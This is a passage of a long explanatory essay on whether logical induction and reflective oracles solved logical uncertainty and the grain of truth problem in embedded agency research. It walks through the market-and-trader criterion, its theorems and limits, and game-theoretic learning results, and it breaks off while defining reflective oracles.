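# Did logical induction and reflective oracles solve their problems in embedded agency?

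## The two problems and what was claimed to be solved

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts in, with no clean boundary between itself and that world. People, firms and robots are all embedded agents. The standard mathematical theories of rational belief and choice describe a reasoner that stands outside its world and has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. Researchers in embedded agency study where those theories fail for a reasoner inside its world, and what could replace them.

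In 2015 and 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematical foundations of safe artificial intelligence, published two results on embedded agency, the second with outside collaborators. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. Reflective oracles are hypothetical devices that let programs reason about other programs that are reasoning about them. Whether the two results solved their problems depends largely on what the problems were and what people claimed at the time.

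### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The usual contrast to an embedded agent is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI considers every program q that could be producing its observations. It gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and drops those that the observations contradict. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights.

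The predictive half of this scheme is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It uses a weighted mixture of all programs that could generate the data. If the mixture gives a hypothesis h the prior weight π(h), it assigns any run of data e a probability of at least π(h)·h(e). This implies the method's main guarantee, that the mixture's total log loss exceeds h's by at most log(1/π(h)), however long the data run on. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most 1,000 bits.

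That guarantee concerns prediction, and it holds even if no program in the mixture is the true one. Stronger guarantees usually need realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, an agent's beliefs can oscillate forever and its probabilities need not match observed frequencies (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

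An embedded agent has particular trouble with that assumption. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent like AIXI to someone playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. They describe an embedded agent as having no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and modify itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings.

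They derive four groups of problems from these complications. Decision theory concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world larger than itself. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can build or become a more capable successor that still serves its goals. Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can avoid creating parts that work against it.

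Logical induction and reflective oracles address two of the problems in the group on world-models. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the November 2018 blog version of that chapter, lists seven. The other five include how to keep one's goals when a better theory of the world no longer contains the things one valued, and how to reason when several copies of oneself may exist.

### Knowing a program without knowing its output

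Suppose someone has read the complete code of a program that prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but has not run it. They know exactly what the program is but not what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this example to distinguish empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Resolving empirical uncertainty about a coin toss requires looking at the coin, whereas thinking alone would settle the digit's parity, given enough time.

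Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda of that period, argue that an agent running as one process inside its environment always reasons under logical uncertainty, because it can never compute the whole environment that contains it.

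More computing time does not remove the difficulty, because no computable probability distribution can respect all the consequences of a consistent theory that has explicit axioms and is rich enough to express arithmetic. If a program could output such probabilities, we could use it to build a complete theory by going through the sentences of the language one at a time. Given the sentences accepted so far, either the next sentence or its negation has a conditional probability of at least one half. The procedure approximates both probabilities until one is clearly above one third, then accepts the corresponding sentence or negation. Every finite stretch of the resulting list has positive probability, so the list never contradicts the theory, and it settles every sentence. By the strengthened form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable procedure can do this.

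Demski and Garrabrant argue that a reasoner must use either an uncomputable distribution, which no embedded agent could hold, or a computable one that is inconsistent. With the inconsistent one, the reasoner could start from rough beliefs and correct them whenever it proves something. But such a prior contains no correct hypothesis, so realizability fails again, and the reasoner's beliefs can swing wildly as it proves more theorems. The classical defence of Bayesian reasoning also fails. It relies on the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone with incoherent beliefs. A reasoner can only be sure of refusing every such set if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and someone who has explored other consequences can always find a bet that it will wrongly accept.

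### Agents that model each other

A second problem arises when the world contains another agent of similar power. Suppose two players each try to predict what the other will do by running the other's program. The first program calls the second, which calls the first, and neither ever returns an answer.

A more powerful machine does not help two players predict each other if both have one. A player with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, could predict any ordinary program. It could not predict an opponent with the same device, because the opponent could find out the prediction and do the opposite. Game theorists can therefore describe a strong player who understands a weak one much more easily than two equal players who understand each other.

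The textbook solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move with probability one third, and knowing this doesn't help the opponent. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory assumes the players already have correct beliefs about each other. They want to know how agents who start without those beliefs could learn them.

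Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a partial answer in 1993. They considered players who repeatedly play a game they know. Each player has a prior over what the others might do and plays the best response to it. If every prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns positive probability to what the other players actually do, then play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also computing best responses to their own priors, so the list of strategies that everyone considers must include the best responses to beliefs about that same list. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large list with this property.

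Small lists of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to construct. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their list contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", together with the strategy that never defects first. Whatever odds a player assigns to these strategies, the best reply is also on the list.

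Suppose the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player might believe that the other almost certainly always defects but might be playing tit for tat. The best plan may then be to defect until the other cooperates and play tit for tat from then on, but that plan is not on the list. Adding it creates new best replies, which have to be added too, and so on. Realizability is often a convenient but false assumption in machine learning, whereas here it can contradict itself. Leike and colleagues cite several earlier proofs that no such list can have certain attractive combinations of properties.

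### What the claimants said

The claim for reflective oracles came first and was the bolder of the two. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the oracles in 2015, and the following year Leike and colleagues presented what they called "a formal and general solution to the full grain of truth problem". Their list of strategies contains every computable one as well as the best responses to a wide range of priors over the list. They described the result as "purely theoretical" but added that programs can approximate it arbitrarily closely. MIRI went a little further in its announcement of 30 June 2016, *New paper* (2016), writing that the results "resolve a longstanding open problem in game theory", but it described the basis they give for approximate equilibria in repeated games as only "somewhat satisfying".

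MIRI's claims about logical uncertainty were more modest. Its *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) still treated the problem as open. One subproblem was to recognise patterns in what can be proved, for instance that a program cannot output both 3 and 4. The other was to recognise statistical patterns, for instance that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. MIRI had simple methods for each, but they did not combine, and Garrabrant arrived at logical induction while trying to achieve both at once.

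In the paper that followed in September, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed "a partial solution". They listed its drawbacks: the algorithm wastes resources, it does not make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take to hold. They called their solution "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The setting was also simplified. Nate Soares, a co-author, told Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded MIRI, that sentences of formal logic were the simplest place to study "toy models of deductively limited reasoning".

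Soares also wrote the public announcement of 12 September, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which has the same heading as the June one. It contains the sentence closest to declaring the problem solved. Soares wrote that Solomonoff had given an ideal method for empirical uncertainty but none for uncertainty about mathematics, and that "Logical induction closes this gap." Solomonoff's method is itself uncomputable, and Soares had just called the new algorithm "theoretical rather than practical", so he meant that it supplied a missing theoretical ideal, not a practical method. MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) describes what the algorithm does without claiming that the problem was solved.

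Two to three years later, Demski and Garrabrant judged the two results quite differently in their survey. They wrote that reflective oracles provide "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem, but that models of agents built on them have "several major limitations". The one they spelled out is that such agents need unlimited processing power and so know all the consequences of their beliefs, which means that this solution to mutual modelling assumes away the problem of logical omniscience. They gave logical induction a single sentence, describing it as "an early attempt" at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction that takes in mathematical uncertainty. Garrabrant was the lead author of the logical induction paper, so he was assessing his own work. The survey's short list of major open problems in world-modelling also includes logical uncertainty but not the grain of truth problem.

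Named researchers have therefore rarely said explicitly that either problem was solved well enough to leave. The title of the 2016 paper and MIRI's announcement do declare the grain of truth problem solved, but this is a problem in game theory, and the declaration does not extend to embedded agents in general. For logical uncertainty, there is one sentence by Soares, but people who worked on the result described it with the words "partial" and "early". A change of subject is weaker evidence that a problem was solved, since researchers may stop publishing on a question because they think it is answered, because they are stuck, or because something else has come to seem more urgent.

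### Three standards of "solved"

The dispute is hard to settle partly because the problem of logical uncertainty has never had a clear test of success. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", and that researchers have instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have. The grain of truth problem is better defined because Kalai and Lehrer's theorem specifies what a prior must contain, but researchers still have to judge how large a "reasonably large" list of strategies should be.

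Soares and Fallenstein make a useful comparison with chess. Before anyone could write a good chess program, someone had to define checkmate and describe the game as a tree of positions that can be searched by trying a line of moves and backing up. Claude Shannon set this out in 1950. A program that searched the full tree would play perfectly, but no computer could ever finish the search. Without the idea, though, there would have been little reason to trust any practical shortcut. Writing an actual chess program is a separate step, because the program has to move before its clock runs out.

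The comparison suggests three standards. A result meets the definition standard if it precisely defines a good reasoner or agent and proves that one can exist. It meets the algorithm standard if it gives a procedure that satisfies or approaches that definition, however much computation it needs. It meets the bounded-agent standard if it describes an agent with limited resources that has to act before it has finished thinking.

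The papers on both results claimed to meet the definition standard. Logical induction also comes with a computable algorithm. Reflective oracles meet the algorithm standard in a weaker sense because they are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Neither paper claimed to meet the bounded-agent standard. Garrabrant and colleagues said outright that their algorithm does not make decisions. The agents of Leike and colleagues do make decisions, but they use an oracle that no limited agent could possess.

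A theory of bounded agents could require far too much computation to run and still meet the bounded-agent standard, provided that the agents it describes are bounded. Demski and Garrabrant say that the answers they want "don't need to run", and they side with the theorist who studies an intractable model to understand something about tractable ones. Their complaint about AIXI is that its unlimited resources make it the wrong kind of object, since an embedded agent has to solve problems "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves.

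## The case that logical induction settled logical uncertainty

In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues presented a single condition that covers both of MIRI's subproblems from April: respecting the logical relations between sentences and matching observed frequencies. They also gave an algorithm that meets it. The condition implies many other properties, and the case that logical uncertainty is settled, at least in theory, depends on how much it implies.

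### Two results that did not combine

The work on logical relations started from coherent probabilities. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if equivalent sentences get the same probability, certain truths get probability 1, and the probability of A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explains why coherence implies logical omniscience. By a theorem Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment for a theory amounts to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. A provable sentence is true in every model, so its probability must be 1.

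Researchers already had algorithms whose probabilities became coherent in the limit. That guarantee is weak because a reasoner could meet it while giving probability 1 to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the day it finished running the program. MIRI's stronger property, inductive coherence, applies to lists of sentences that a program can generate quickly. Suppose such a list is divided into groups of three sentences, with exactly one true sentence in each group. For large n, the probabilities in the nth group must sum to nearly 1 on day n, even if finding the true sentence takes far longer. The probability of a contradiction must also fall to 0, and probabilities must converge along any list in which each sentence implies the next.

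MIRI treated matching frequencies as a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes successive forecasts and learns from the results. The program sees the outputs of many small computations and must predict those of large ones. Because a large computation can take arbitrarily long to finish, the program may make thousands of forecasts before it finds out that the early ones were wrong. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's algorithm therefore compares forecasting methods only on forecasts spaced widely enough that each result arrives before the next one used in the comparison. It converges on the best available predictions, though with very weak bounds on how long that takes. The algorithm did not seem to help with logical relations, and the method for logical relations did not seem to help with frequencies.

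### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced both methods with an imaginary stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%. The market is the sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, which some computer program must be able to generate.

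The reasoner's evidence comes from a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences in which each set contains the one before. The set Dₙ holds everything proved by day n. In the standard example, it holds every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. For each sentence it trades, the strategy gives a formula that turns prices up to and including that day's into a number of shares to buy or sell. Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning the time they need to write the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their formulas must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. For example, a trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, but it may buy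 less as the price approaches 50 cents and then gradually start to sell.

The framework uses worlds to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and is "propositionally consistent", meaning that it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can still be mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 3 and a 7 is plausible until the deductive process reveals something that rules it out. The framework gives up logical omniscience by allowing such worlds. A program can check the rules for "and", "or" and "not" on any finite set of sentences, but no program can check full logical consistency.

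Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The net cost is $2.47. If the deductive process has revealed nothing yet, there is a plausible world in which 1 + 1 ≠ 2 and the conjecture is true. In that world the trader's purchases are worthless and it owes $4 on the shares it sold, so its net worth is −$6.47. Once the process reveals "1 + 1 = 2", the trader is ahead in every plausible world, by $0.53 if the conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false.

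A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. In symbols, let Tᵢ be the trader's deal on day i, including the cash it paid or received, and let W(T) be the value of T in world W. Exploitation means that the set

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is then short:

> A market meets the criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

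A logical inductor is any market that meets the logical induction criterion. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak version of the condition that forbids Dutch books. A logical inductor may accept bets that are sure to lose, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

A trader can profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose the deductive process reveals "φ or ψ" but never settles either sentence alone. A trader that bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5, and its shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The criterion therefore also constrains the prices of sentences that the axioms leave open.

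### A list of theorems at 40 cents

This example shows how the criterion forces prices to move. A program writes down one new theorem each day, and the market always prices the newest one at 40 cents. Each theorem's proof arrives ten days later. A trader buys one share of the newest theorem every day. The trader's net worth is lowest in the world where every unproved sentence is false, and highest in the world where they are all true.

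| Day | Paid so far | Shares proved | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.00 | 0 | −$4.00 | $6.00 |
| 17 | $6.80 | 7 | $0.20 | $10.20 |
| 100 | $40.00 | 90 | $50.00 | $60.00 |
| 1,000 | $400.00 | 990 | $590.00 | $600.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4, and its profit grows by 60 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. Raising the price to 90 cents would only slow the profit growth to 10 cents a day. The market can avoid exploitation only if the price of the newest theorem approaches $1.

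If the proofs take longer and longer to arrive, this simple trader fails. Suppose the proof of φₙ arrives on day n². By day 10,000 the trader has spent $4,000 and only 100 of its shares have paid off, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$3,900 and still falling. Another trader buys one share and waits for the proof before buying the next. It buys φ₂ on day 2, φ₄ on day 4, φ₁₆ on day 16 and φ₂₅₆ on day 256. It never has more than 40 cents at stake and gains 60 cents each time. By day 65,536 it has made only $2.40, but its profit has no upper limit, so a price of 40 cents still violates the criterion. The criterion doesn't limit how long the profit takes to build up, which is why guarantees derived from it can take so long to take effect.

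### How the algorithm finds its prices

It is not obvious that any market can meet the criterion, because there are infinitely many efficient traders, and they react to the same prices that are supposed to keep them from exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market that meets it by merging all the traders into one and then finding prices at which the merged trader has almost nothing to gain.

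The algorithm first lists the traders. No general test can determine whether a program always runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, which includes every efficient trader. To get a trader's strategy for day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid trading strategy by then, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader makes no trades that day.

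The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Before each deal, it scales the order down so that the copy with budget b cannot fall below −b dollars in any plausible world, and it stops the copy from trading if the original trader would already have lost that much on an earlier day. A trader that exploits the market has limited possible losses, so at least one budget is large enough never to restrict its trades. The copy with that budget makes the same trades as the original and so exploits the market too.

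A single "trading firm" combines all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite. The copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets is 2, so the firm can never lose more than $2. If even one copy's profits grow without limit, the firm's weighted share of them eventually exceeds any losses from the other copies. The firm therefore exploits the market whenever any efficient trader does, so the algorithm only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

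A fixed-point argument shows that there are always prices at which the firm can't profit from that day's trades. It uses a rule for adjusting trial prices for the sentences the firm wants to trade. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, the rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the firm is buying must already be priced at $1, since otherwise the rule would have raised its price, and any sentence it is selling must already be priced at $0. Neither trade can make a profit, because a share pays between $0 and $1.

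Suppose the market trades shares in a single sentence. One trader always orders 0.7 − p shares at price p, where a negative number means a sale, and another orders 0.3 − p. If their weights in the firm are 1/4 and 1/8, the firm's orders cancel out at a price of about 57 cents, which is between the two traders' opinions and closer to that of the trader with more weight. If the sentence turns out to be true, the trader that sold it loses money, and its budget may force it to trade less in future. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach, since it combines many programs and gives more weight to those early in the list.

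The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. The proof works for every deductive process.

### What the criterion implies

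The proofs of the main theorems all show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could exploit that to make unlimited money. Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of a sentence φ kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low and sell high forever. So every price settles to a limit, P∞(φ).

The limiting prices are coherent in the sense that Yuan describes. If φ and ψ were mutually exclusive and the price of "φ or ψ" stayed below the sum of their separate prices, a trader could buy "φ or ψ", sell φ and ψ, and keep the difference every day. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had coherence in the limit. For theorems, this is also a modest achievement, because a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0, change it to 1 when a proof arrives, and be right about every theorem in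 the limit without ever predicting one.

The provability induction theorem rules out such a reasoner. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but this might take until day 2ⁿ or much longer. For large n, a logical inductor still gives the claim about input n a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who in their telling learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

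The same reasoning covers relations between sentences that are not all true. The claims that the slow program outputs 0, that it outputs 1 and that it outputs 2 may each be true on some inputs and false on others, but their probabilities for input n come to sum to nearly 1 by day n. More generally, if an efficient program can write down linear constraints that always hold among certain sentences, the probabilities come to satisfy those constraints. If exactly three of every seven sentences on a list are true, the seven probabilities come to sum to about 3, even while the individual probabilities change as new evidence arrives. This includes everything that inductive coherence requires and much more.

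The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies supplies the other property from April. For example, each claim in a sequence might state that a particular digit of π is a 7, with the positions growing so quickly that nobody can compute the digits in time. The claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10% if about 10% are true in the long run in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses the market's prices. By the theorem, the price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 10 cents. At 20 cents, a trader could gain about 10 cents per share on average by selling. This result depends on the digits of π being pseudorandom in this sense, which the theorem does not prove.

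Some unpredictable lists of sentences have no long-run frequency of truths. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on whether a single distant digit of π is even. Each block is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the fraction of truths never settles. A stronger version of the theorem still gives 50%, again assuming that the digits are hard to predict. It measures the frequency only over selections of sentences spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next guess, an idea introduced in the April work on online learning.

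Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. If a market infinitely often assigns a probability of about 80% to sentences from a list of decidable claims, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. A forecaster could also achieve this by giving 80% to sentences it is certain are true, to offset bad guesses elsewhere. A further theorem rules this out by showing that, wherever the frequencies converge, no efficient rule that uses the market's prices can pick out sentences on which those prices are predictably too high or too low.

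For sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and simpler sentences stay further from the extremes. This lets a logical inductor predict both observations and theorems. Suppose that new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms contain no information, stand for a stream of observed bits. The limiting probability of any finite string of bits is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it, but no fixed fraction guarantees the reverse. This theorem gives some precise meaning to Soares's claim that logical induction closes a gap that Solomonoff left, although it applies only to the limiting probabilities, not to those on any particular day.

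### A sentence about its own price

Because a program generates the prices, sentences of arithmetic can describe them. One such sentence is "φ has a probability above 70% on day n", and the market can assign it a probability on that same day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large n, this probability is close to 1 if the price of φ is clearly above 70 cents and close to 0 if it is clearly below. Logical inductors thus come to have accurate probabilities for statements about their own current probabilities, though not necessarily when the price is very near the threshold.

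The blur is needed because sentences can refer to their own prices. A standard construction introduced by Gödel gives a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. It resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". If the price is 70 cents, χₙ is true and a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false and a seller gains 90 cents. Traders can profit in either case, so the price has to approach 80 cents as n grows.

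At exactly 80 cents, however, χₙ is false, because 80 is not below 80. If the price were exactly 80 cents every day, selling a share each day would bring in unlimited money. Instead, the price comes so close to 80 cents that no permitted trader can profit from which side it is on. In the long run the sentence is true about 80% of the time, in the sense that the running fraction of truths keeps returning to that value. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining that a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Growing confident in the claim would make it false and growing doubtful would make it true, which would push your probability so close to 80% that you could not tell whether the scanner would read it as below 80%.

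This solution depends on the rule that traders must be continuous. Without it, a trader could buy χₙ at any price below 80 cents, sell it at any other price, and profit whatever the market did, so no market could meet the criterion. A sceptic might say that the rule defines the paradox away. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that it amounts to letting traders see prices only to finite precision. That is a reasonable limit on a limited agent, and the precision can be arbitrarily fine as long as it is not perfect. But the rule makes self-reference harmless only for probabilities, not for statements that must be exactly true or false.

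The theorems about future beliefs contain a similar exception. On average, a logical inductor's current probability for a sentence matches the probability it expects to assign later. Roughly, it also trusts its later self: given that its probability for φ will be above p on some later day, its current probability for φ is at least about p. The exception arises when φ is a sentence such as "my probability for φ on that later day will be below 50%". Given that the later probability is exactly 50%, φ must be false, and a logical inductor gives it a probability close to 0. Given only that the later probability is extremely close to 50%, it gives φ a probability of about 50%. A logical inductor can therefore trust its future probabilities in ordinary cases without relying on them when a paradox makes them misleading.

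A formal theory like Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. But a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns a probability, on each day n, to the claim that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, that probability approaches 1 as n increases. The probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

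### One condition and the properties that follow

Defenders start from seventeen properties that philosophers, logicians and computer scientists had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty, some since the 1950s and 1960s. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of these properties: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. Ten more follow from those two, including coherence in the limit, approximate coherence before the limit, calibration, the learning of frequencies, a workable form of conditional probability, self-knowledge and self-trust.

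Ten of the twelve demands follow from one condition that mentions none of them. This is more impressive than an algorithm built to satisfy each demand separately, which would prove only that the demands are compatible. A similar argument supports probability theory, whose laws all follow from the requirement to avoid Dutch books. The method of proof also extends well beyond the published list. Prices must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient program can detect and bet on, so researchers do not need a new algorithm each time they think of another thing a good reasoner should notice. The case is strong by the definition standard, because earlier work offered separate requirements without explaining what they had in common, while "Logical Induction" gives a precise condition that implies most of them and that a market can provably meet. The algorithm is also computable, unlike Solomonoff's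 method.

One of the five remaining properties is impossible for any computable method that is also coherent in the limit. Gaifman had proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general claim, and eventually all of them, should become certain of the claim. A logical inductor comes to accept every checkable instance of the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but never becomes certain of the claim itself. Counting this against logical induction would mean giving up computability or coherence. The algorithm is also inefficient and doesn't direct its computation towards the questions that matter for a decision, and both failures are more serious for an embedded agent. For the last two properties, Garrabrant and colleagues call it unclear whether the probabilities make sense for impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if a true theorem were false, and whether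 old evidence can support a newly invented theory.

Another objection applies to the criterion itself, whatever algorithm one uses. A market that meets the criterion would still meet it if someone replaced all of its prices on the 23rd day, or for the first million days, with zeros. The criterion therefore allows nonsense over any finite period, which is odd for a definition of good reasoning. Solomonoff's guarantee is better in this respect because its limit on excess loss holds at every moment.

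The published algorithm does better than the criterion requires. The firm's total gain stays below $1 and its copies together can never lose more than $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3·2^(k+b) dollars. That limit holds on every day and has much the same form as Solomonoff's, but it is very loose. For the hundredth trader on the list with a budget of $1, it exceeds 10³⁰ dollars. The criterion looks incomplete on this point rather than mistaken, and a defender can fairly say that a stricter definition could require such a limit.

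The philosopher David Corfield raised a different doubt soon after publication, in the discussion under Yuan's post. He argued that mathematicians form their hunches largely by seeing analogies, as when Leonhard Euler treated a function with infinitely many roots as if it were an ordinary polynomial, and that an account of degrees of belief in mathematics should have a place for this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the paper, replied that logical inductors do pick up some analogies. If an efficient program can list two families of hard statements whose truth values usually agree, the prices in one family come to track those in the other, unless a better guide is available. He also argued that if some mental procedure lets mathematicians make accurate creative leaps, an efficient trader could presumably use it too, and the market would have to do at least as well. The mathematician Mike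 Shulman found the point about the two families philosophically interesting, but doubted that many real analogies between fields take the form of two lists of statements matched one for one.

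## The case that reflective oracles settled self-reference among agents

The case for reflective oracles starts from the convergence theorem behind the grain of truth problem. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved it for players who repeat one game forever, see every move and value later rounds less than earlier ones. Each player knows their own payoffs but doesn't need to know anyone else's or assume the others are rational.

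### Learning to predict an opponent

Suppose a player gives the opponent's actual strategy a prior probability of one in a thousand. By the same bound that applies to Solomonoff's mixture, the player's total log loss over the infinite game exceeds that of someone who knows the strategy by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Because this excess is finite, the player can make only a limited number of bad forecasts and eventually predicts about as well as someone who knows the strategy. Players who choose best responses to nearly correct predictions are close to a Nash equilibrium, which is how Kalai and Lehrer reached their result.

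The economists Miller and Sanchirico (1996) questioned the relevance of Kalai and Lehrer's result. They traced the convergence to a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which concerns two people who watch the same sequence of events. If the two agree at the start on which events are possible, their opinions about the future will converge. In Miller and Sanchirico's view, the players converge only because the theorem assumes a good deal of agreement beforehand.

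The agreement also looked hard to reach. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose both use deterministic strategies and each has learned to predict the other. Then both would win every round, which is impossible, so at least one of them must be predicting badly or failing to act on a good prediction.

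John Nachbar developed this kind of conflict into general theorems in 1997 and 2005. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, a sequel to the 2016 paper on reflective oracles, list four properties that no set of strategies can combine in games like matching pennies:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
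- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, never lead outside the set.
- Every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart there, which only takes actions that the randomising strategy takes with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a more negative result by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. A rational player of matching pennies will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If the added amounts come from a continuous range, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players don't randomise and face the conflict between deterministic strategies. Foster and Young concluded that in some very simple games players almost never learn to predict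 each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle answers yes or no to questions about programs. The programs may toss coins, and they may also consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks, roughly, whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

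- If T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
- If T outputs 0 on input x with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

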